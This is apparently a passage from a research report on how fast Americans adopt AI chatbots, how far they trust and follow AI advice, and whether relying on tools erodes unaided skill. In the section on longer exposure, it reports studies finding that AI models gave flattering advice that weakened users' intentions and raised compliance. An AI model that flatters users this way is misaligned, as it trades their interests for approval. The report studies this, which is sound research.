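Pew changed its question in 2026. It previously asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had "ever used" it. It now asks everyone which of several chatbots they "ever use". Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped should answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the old wording might have produced a figure above 44%. If it had produced 48%, the curve with a 100% ceiling would reach 90% in early 2030 instead of late 2031, and the curve with a 60% ceiling would have reached 54% in November 2026. But a list of brand names may remind people of chatbots they have used, which would raise the new figure, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

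Pew's questions about news show how large such effects can be. In 2025, 25% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely. In February 2026, in a different survey, Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up only 13% of adults. Use almost certainly didn't halve in between. People who rarely do something seem to answer "no" when asked if they ever do it.

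Other polls give different levels. In the same month as Pew's 49%, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. In a March poll for the research institute Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week, whereas 34% of adults in Pew's survey used a chatbot at least several times a week. Respondents may count some products as AI services that they would not count as chatbots. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) cites a Census Bureau figure of 57% for June 2025, but that is the share of adults who said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months.

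The surveys also disagree on the trend, which is a bigger problem for a forecaster than their different levels. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on three polls with the same question, puts the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives at 51% in April 2025, 42% in August and 38% in November. NORC, a survey research organisation, treats the last two figures as level. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) also reports no change in frequent use since November 2025, although it covers only people familiar with AI tools. But Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% in February 2026 to 65% in May.

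If the last of these is right, weekly use has already passed the 60% ceiling. PPC Land (2026) reports samples of about 1,000 adults each and a margin of error of 3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 13 points. Still, a single rise between two waves of one tracker is weak evidence for a forecast, especially when another pollster found no change in frequent use at about the same time. Much of the rise came from Gemini, whose weekly use went from 25% to 38%. Google can show Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot, and some of them may count as users in one survey but not in another. Pew's chatbot question also leaves out people who read the AI summaries above search results but don't use chatbots. Sixty percent of adults say they read these summaries.

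Differences between countries add to the uncertainty. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on online surveys in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Average weekly use of generative AI across the six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, roughly three times as fast as internet use had spread in its early years. In the US it rose only from 31% to 36%. Even with a ceiling of 100% in both cases, a logistic curve reaches 90% around 2029 for the six-country average and in the late 2030s for the US. The American slowdown could mean use there was nearing a ceiling, but Pew found rapid growth over much the same period. The institute's samples come from opt-in online panels, whose members tend to be better educated than the public.

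A survey series with fixed wording would help most. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly tracker, begun in October 2026, that will use the same core questions with a random sample of Americans each time. These questions differ slightly from those in Epoch AI's earlier polls, so the useful record starts with the tracker.

### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

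Better surveys would reduce the noise, but part of the difficulty comes from the shape of the curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Sigmoids behaving badly* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-shaped curve). Early growth depends almost entirely on r, because the term that slows it down, 1 - A/K, is still close to one. The first readings therefore give a good estimate of the growth rate but hardly any information about the ceiling. Readings after the midpoint give a better estimate of the ceiling but less information about the growth rate.

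Sandberg and colleagues used artificial data to test how well early growth predicts a logistic curve's ceiling. They drew five noisy points from the first half of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and did this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look more reliable than it is, because a real forecaster gets only one attempt, which the researchers warn is far less certain. The simulation also assumed that the true curve was logistic. With other S-shaped curves, early data may contain no information about the ceiling. The researchers give a family of curves that grow identically until each reaches half its own ceiling, so even a forecaster with perfect early measurements could not tell them apart.

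In another example, closer to the chatbot case, they simulated two epidemics in a population made up of a small group and a large one. The large group was much more resistant in one simulation than in the other, but the infection curves matched for 18 days before separating. Chatbots, too, spread first among the young and the educated. In early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. A national curve dominated by these early users is weak evidence of what everyone else will do.

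Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. According to *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, ceilings estimated with the Bass model are often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias in logistic fits and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle stages of growth.

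This bias is a reason to discount the slightly better fit of the lower ceilings to Pew's four readings, but it does not justify assuming a ceiling of 100%, since online health searching levelled off below that. A ceiling between 65% and 90% seems reasonable for the share of people who use a chatbot at all, which is what Pew measures. The lower figure is roughly the share of adults under 30 who already use one, and the upper figure is close to the share of internet users who came to use search engines. The range rests more on judgement than on curve fitting. The share who use a chatbot daily could keep rising for years after overall use levels off, as daily searching did.

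## How far people trust, check and follow AI advice

Adoption curves show how many people use AI, but not what they do with its answers. Pollsters usually ask about trust, which is easier to ask about, and mostly find that it is low. Experiments come closer to measuring behaviour, and their participants accept AI answers far more often than one would expect from the polls.

### Health advice

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June, which found that 34% used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used one to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used one to decide whether to see a doctor.

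Most of these users approve of the answers, but fewer than half rate them highly. Of Pew's chatbot health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful and 5% found it of little or no help. In KFF's (2026) February and March poll of 1,343 adults, 92% of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, but only 19% were very satisfied.

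People who have used AI for health advice trust it much more than people who have not. In the same KFF poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports an October 2025 NORC poll of 1,096 adults, in which 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider and another 15% trusted it just as much.

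KFF also found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional. The 58% is close to the 2012 figure for online searches, when 53% of people who tried to diagnose a condition online talked to a clinician about what they found. So far there is no sign that chatbot users skip the doctor more often than people who searched online did, although the two surveys asked different questions.

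Following up with a doctor is an imperfect measure of whether people check AI advice. Some patients already had an appointment and would have seen the doctor anyway, and 28% of AI health users said a major reason for asking was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. As with the online diagnosers of 2012, not everyone who didn't see a doctor had deferred to the advice they got. With those reservations, multiplying KFF's figures suggests that about 12% of American adults asked AI a physical health question within a year and did not follow up with a provider.

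Young adults are the exception to the reassuring average. Thirty-six percent of those under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and not followed up, so more than half of the young users did not follow up. Among adults aged 30 and over, the share who had asked without following up was about half as large. The sample of young adults is small, and young people have fewer serious illnesses. They were also much more likely than older adults to say that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

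In a larger KFF (2026) poll of 2,480 adults, conducted in May, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few people check what they read. But its figures on checking come from social media users, 36% of whom said they verified health information with a professional at least most of the time. The equivalent figure for chatbots would be more useful for forecasting than any of the trust questions.

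The level of use is uncertain. The May poll puts monthly use at 29%, while the earlier one found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health at all in the past year. Together, these figures would mean that nine in ten people who use AI for health in a given year do so every month, which seems unlikely. Different wording probably explains most of why the figures are so close. The rise since 2024 is more certain, because NORC repeated its own survey and also found a jump. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases were among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

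### News and elections

A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The figures come from the institute's annual *Digital News Report*, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the United States, Haner found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. A smaller share of American adults, 8%, used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

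Across the institute's whole sample, 20% of people trust chatbots for news, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The share who trust chatbots for news is 44% among people who use them for that purpose and 17% among everyone else. In Britain the overall figure is 6%, according to Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 42% of those users said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Press Gazette quotes the 42% figure. The 4% figure that also circulates is correct too, but it counts the same people as a share of the whole sample. That figure is useful to publishers worried about traffic, while the share among chatbot news users is more relevant to forecasting verification. It ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

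Even the 42% figure probably overstates how much people check. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. Users also click for reasons other than checking, and 51% of those who click through from a chatbot do so because they want more detail. Still, they are more likely than people who click through from search engines or social media to want to verify the news or learn more about its source.

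Haner found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. To notice the errors, they must have compared the news with something else, such as another report or their own knowledge, so they still do at least some independent checking. Use has kept growing despite the errors, just as people kept using search engines despite contradictory results.

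### Money

The gap between trust and use is clearest in financial advice, because the pollsters also asked about human advisers. ABC News' *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026) reports a March and April Gallup survey of 5,075 Americans aged 21 and over. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI for it. Around three in ten of all adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, and 3% had a great deal.

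About eight in ten had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but only a third of advice seekers had consulted one. The most common source was their own internet research, at 73%. A quarter of Gen Z and millennial advice seekers used AI, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Baby boomers were more likely to go to a professional, at 55% compared with 14% of Gen Z.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* gives a much higher figure in its headline than Gallup's one in five. Gallup's figure is a share of people who had sought advice from somewhere in the past year, so the two are hard to reconcile without a large difference in what counts as asking. The article also describes research by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would move people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend, although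 the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a shock to income and at rebalancing a portfolio. If he is right, many people who distrust AI on money would do better to defer to it on most questions, but most users would not know to look out for the few predictable exceptions.

### Why low trust has not held back use

| Kind of advice | Share who use AI for it | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Trust among everyone |
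|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health (US) | 29% in the past year | 69% | 18% | about 33% (calculated) |
| Mental health (US) | 16% in the past year | 62% | 16% | about 23% (calculated) |
| News (48 markets) | 10% weekly | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| Money (US) | about 20% of advice seekers | no figure | no figure | about 30% |

Part of the explanation is that non-users dominate any national average when few people use a technology. If the share who get news from chatbots doubled from 10% to 20%, and trust stayed at 44% among users and 17% among non-users, overall trust would rise only from 20% to about 22%. A pollster could therefore report that the public was as sceptical as before.

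Health would be different because the gap in trust between users and non-users is so wide. Doubling the number of people who use AI for health would raise overall trust from 33% to about 48%, provided that newcomers came to trust it as much as today's users do. It is not yet clear whether they will. If trying a chatbot creates trust, average trust should rise as use spreads. But if people who already trusted AI were the first to use it, newcomers will be more sceptical and trust among users should fall. Polls over the next two years should show which explanation is right, and the first-time users in NORC's latest survey are the most important group to follow.

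A second reason is that trust questions are about AI in general, while a user decides whether to accept a particular answer. Someone can doubt that chatbots are reliable on health and still accept what one of them says about a sore knee. The user also compares the chatbot with whatever else is available at that moment, and late in the evening there may be no alternative. In KFF's March poll, 65% of AI health users said that wanting quick information was a major reason for using it, and only 18% said that a major reason was believing it was as reliable as a health care provider. The financial survey suggests that trust and use also differ for human advice, since most people trust financial advisers but most advice seekers don't use one.

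Stated worries are weak restraints in other ways too. In that poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. But 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded some, and 65% of those who had were concerned about its privacy. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for loneliness, while 23% thought the opposite. Yet younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support.

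General unease about AI has also persisted as use has grown. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that more Americans expect AI to hurt society than to help it. A survey by The Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC, 2026) also found continued scepticism, although daily chatbot use had risen from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. (Pew's figure for daily use is about twice as high, perhaps because the AP-NORC survey was about sources of information.) The same survey found that the share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal government information about health care had fallen from 26% to 16%. Declining trust in other sources could lead people to rely more on AI even if they don't trust AI more.

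Trust is still a fair guide to who will use AI advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, against 21% of those who were more concerned. Reuters Institute found that, across countries, chatbot use for news follows trust more closely than social media use does, which it attributes to people choosing chatbots more deliberately. But trust is a poor guide to how fast use will grow, and it will probably become a worse guide as AI answers appear where people didn't choose to use them.

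### A trial of personal advice

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults online, in a sample designed to be representative. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a personal issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and about 95% returned to answer.

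Of the people who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Chatbots give advice even when nobody asks for it, and people can easily say they followed a suggestion such as trying a new recipe. The 75.6% figure is usually quoted, but the difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a better measure of what was specific to personal advice.

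Giving the model personal details, such as a participant's age and questionnaire answers, raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the model received little information, and Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots that remember months of conversation. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. If experience is the cause, more people will follow AI advice as they gain experience, but people inclined to take a chatbot's advice may just use chatbots more.

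Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. The researchers took this as a sign that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. They may be right, but almost all of the advice was sound. A second AI model screened every message and blocked the harmful ones, and the researchers judged only 0.09% of messages potentially harmful. Following high-stakes advice as readily as trivial advice is not a mistake when nearly all of it is good. A study would have to include some bad advice to test whether people can recognize it.

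The trial has other limits as evidence about a whole population. Its central measure is self-reported, and participants may have wanted to please the researchers. It did not record whether anyone consulted a friend or a doctor before acting, so some of the 75.6% may have followed the advice only after checking it. The trial also tested only a single conversation, whereas many users return to the same chatbot for months.

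Research on longer exposure is only beginning. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised AI, reviews experiments in which AI models gave more flattering advice on personal matters than human advisers did. In one follow-up experiment, such advice weakened people's intentions to behave well towards others. In another, repeated exposure affected their satisfaction with their social lives. In the British trial, flattery by the chatbot was associated with a higher rate of following its advice, although Luettgau and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis. Following the advice on personal issues brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

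### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to deference as defined here. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot on any puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer on the others, with a confident explanation either way.

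Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people asked the chatbot for help. Across all the puzzles where a wrong answer was available, people asked for help and adopted that answer about 42% of the time. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the same errors that people make unaided. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, the drop was 27 points when they did. By this rough calculation, only about a third of the people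 who adopted a wrong answer would have solved the puzzle by themselves.

Deferring to the chatbot also raised scores on average. The chatbot was right about half the time, and participants with access to it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have raised their scores whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on most everyday questions. Someone who looks only at results therefore has little reason to stop deferring, even though doing so leaves them exposed to the chatbot's errors.

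Participants lost their sense of when they might be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than people who received fewer. KFF found that most regular users believe they can tell true health information from false, but this result gives reason to doubt that belief. Participants overrode wrong answers more often than right ones (20% against 7%), so they were not accepting everything blindly, but the difference was small compared with their confidence.

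In this experiment, participants whose trust in AI, measured by questionnaire, was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of adopting a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test adopted fewer wrong answers. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in one further experiment, and small payments for correct answers with feedback after each puzzle in another. Neither change removed the effect. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

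The sensible response to a hard question is often to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI model they used was almost always wrong.

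In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Participants with AI also got fewer answers right. In the third experiment, they were correct on 10% of questions and rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, while those without AI were correct on 28% and rated their confidence at 30.

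Financial incentives reduced people's reliance on AI somewhat. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When they reminded people of this before every question, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41% of the time. The incentive made both groups a little more cautious. The researchers had predicted that it would have a weaker effect on declining among people with AI, but they did not find this.

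The final experiment is the most relevant to AI summaries in search results because the AI's answer appeared automatically. The share of participants who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Choosing not to consult a chatbot therefore offers little protection when its answers appear anyway.

These experiments used film trivia and puzzles, where an error could not badly hurt anyone, unlike in a decision about surgery. The researchers also made errors much more common than they are in practice. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, and found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash frequently answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments estimate how often people accept a wrong answer, but how often a population acts on wrong answers also depends on how often the AI is wrong. AI error rates have been falling, which reduces the harm from deference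 without making people defer less.

### Clicks and conversation logs

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial conditions of experiments. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports a Pew analysis of searches made in March 2025. Users who came across an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than users who did not. This observed behaviour contrasts with the 42% of chatbot news users who say they regularly click through, although the products differ. The analysis doesn't prove that the summaries stopped people from checking, because Google decides which searches get one, and these may be simple questions that a sentence can answer. People may also click on links for reasons other than checking.

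Companies that run chatbots can see much more, and two have published large studies. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT messages classified about half as requests for information or advice, and most of the rest as requests to produce something, such as a piece of writing. Personal advice is a smaller part. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users regularly ask for it. These figures don't measure what people did with the advice.

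In a January 2026 analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude, Anthropic looked for those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example when someone had Claude write an entire message to a partner and apparently sent it word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and became more frequent over time. Users rated such conversations more favourably than others.

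Anthropic's figure of one in a thousand and the four in five from Shaw and Nave's experiment measure different things. Anthropic counted extreme cases that were visible in the text of conversations. Ordinary deference leaves almost no trace there, because people close the window whether they accept the answer, reject it or go to ask a pharmacist. Company logs can show whether extreme cases are becoming more common, but even billions of conversations can't show what share of users defer unless someone also asks those users what they did next.

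### Checks that lead back to an AI

Some of the checking people do may be less independent than it looks. Seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). But 77% now come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). A person who doubts a chatbot and searches for a second opinion may read only another AI's answer at the top of the page. The two systems may have learned from the same web pages and share the same mistake.

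The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news have used them to assess whether a news source is reliable. This can be reasonable, as a chatbot may have more information about an obscure website than the reader does. But people then rely on the AI to evaluate the sources they would otherwise use to check it.

People ask for better sourcing, and roughly half of American adults told NORC that they would have more confidence in AI health information if they were told clearly where it came from. Links to sources would make checking easier for people who open them, but could also reassure the many who never open them.

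## How relying on a tool changes unaided skill

People need some skill of their own to check an AI's answer without asking another AI. Relying on AI may make them less able to check answers themselves, in three ways. They can lose a skill because they no longer practise it. They can fail to learn it because a tool did the work when they would have been practising. Or they can keep the skill but lose confidence in it and stop trying.

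These three processes would run at different speeds. Today's adults could lose skills within a few years, whereas a skill that young people never learn disappears only as they replace older generations. People could lose confidence quickly and might also regain it quickly. Asking people whether they could manage alone doesn't show which process is at work, so the evidence has to come mainly from testing them without the tool.

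### Drivers who follow satellite navigation

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of -0.26, on a scale from -1 to 1) and drew poorer maps afterwards (-0.22). These links are weak, and the stronger one accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people.

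About three years later, 13 of the drivers returned for an unplanned follow-up. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (correlation of -0.52) and on one of the two final trials in a maze (-0.68). But for the two trials combined, the correlation was -0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 13. Hours of GPS use predicted decline on three of eleven measures.

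Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, because heavy users did not think they had a worse sense of direction than light users did. If weak navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, they would presumably have known they were weak. But this rules out only people who compensate knowingly. A driver who pays little attention to her surroundings may enjoy following instructions without thinking of herself as a bad navigator. The follow-up data barely support the argument, since the correlation between GPS use and change in sense of direction could lie anywhere from -0.92 to 0.98.

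Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know slightly less about their environment (a correlation of -0.18) and to report a poorer sense of direction (-0.25). GPS use had no statistically significant correlation with wayfinding, the ability to choose and follow a route to a destination (0.07). The reviewers rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias, though only five of the 23 were rated high.

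Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments measured how well people found their way while using GPS, so the wayfinding result offers little reassurance about unaided skill. The ninth tested people before and after they used GPS and found no effect. Most of the experiments on environmental knowledge asked what people remembered of a place they had just explored with GPS. Two found that GPS users did worse than others, two that they did better on some measure, and two no difference. Even if GPS users had consistently done worse, that would not have shown a loss of ability, because a driver who can't sketch today's route may just not have been paying attention.

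Weak navigation may also lead people to rely on GPS. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 249 young adults in which those who felt more dependent on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction (-0.56) and more anxiety about finding their way (0.43). Among the 61 who were also tested on a virtual campus, those who felt more dependent did worse (-0.34), but performance had no significant link with any specific use of GPS, including turn-by-turn directions. Participants used GPS most for traffic and arrival times, which a mental map cannot provide, and used it less in familiar places. Topete and colleagues say their data cannot show whether GPS weakens navigators, weak navigators prefer GPS, or each reinforces the other. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) reports another study in which relying on GPS had no apparent effect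 on wayfinding.

The results of the navigation studies are compatible with a small loss of skill through disuse, but they would look much the same if people with a poor sense of direction simply used GPS more.

### Facts that people expect to look up

Search engines raised a similar worry about memory. In a 2011 paper in *Science*, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues had people type trivia statements into a computer. Participants who believed the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. The result became known as the "Google effect", although the experiment did not require anyone to use Google.

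Later replications were mixed. A project led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments in 2018 and could not reproduce another finding from the same paper, that hard questions make people think of computers. In 2021, Schooler and Storm did reproduce the finding that people remember information better when they believe it will be erased, but only when participants had reason to trust the computer's saving process. Even if the original result holds, it concerns facts that people never stored because they expected to find them again, and does not show that their memory got worse.

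### Doctors after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether skill fades. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, when doctors used it only on some days. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

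The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But during the second period Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, performing almost twice as many examinations as before. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

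Another of the study's figures makes it more plausible that there may have been less to find in the second period. The detection rate with AI in that period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced, even though earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had already weakened doctors' unaided performance in those earlier trials, which made the AI look more useful than it was.

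The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell by a statistically insignificant three percentage points. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck (regression to the mean).

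*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors performed after they stopped using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it.

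For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been less attentive without it. That would be a loss of vigilance rather than skill, and it may disappear once they stop using AI entirely. The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and normal improvement during the study could have hidden a loss.

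*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* comments on a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and calls this result a reassuring signal. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is therefore weaker than the much-quoted six-point fall suggests.

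### Practising with a chatbot

Experiments give evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with the control group, students with the chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Because students were randomly assigned, this is far stronger evidence than the navigation surveys, but it shows that they learned less from practice, not that they lost skills they already had.

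*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also looks for the effect outside experiments, in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and students who were and weren't supervised, and finds that AI reduced both study time and how much students learned. Because there was no random assignment, this finding assumes that nothing else caused the differences in study time and learning.

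In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions to fraction problems or reading questions and let some participants ask it for help. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

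| Experiment | Problems solved after losing AI | Problems solved by people who never had AI | Problems skipped (after losing AI / never had AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people analysed | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, because the AI allowed weak participants to pass. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before the AI became available, so the six-point gap there is a better estimate for fractions.

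Participants who asked the AI for answers had missed practice that the others got, and some had apparently become less willing to try. They had not forgotten how to subtract fractions, because a quarter of an hour is too short for that. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

### Skill without confidence

Skipping is the closest measure of lost confidence in these studies. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem had chosen not to attempt it. In the second experiment, though, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers to problems they attempted.

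Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After a tool has answered in seconds, unaided work may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who seldom work alone also don't find out what they are capable of. Either could lead someone to ask a chatbot about a problem they could have solved, which would leave them with even less experience of working alone.

In navigation, confidence seems to be a poor guide to skill. Dahmani and Bohbot found that people who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower (-0.58), but people who had used it for more hours did not. These ratings had no significant link with performance in one maze. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more errors on the final trials.

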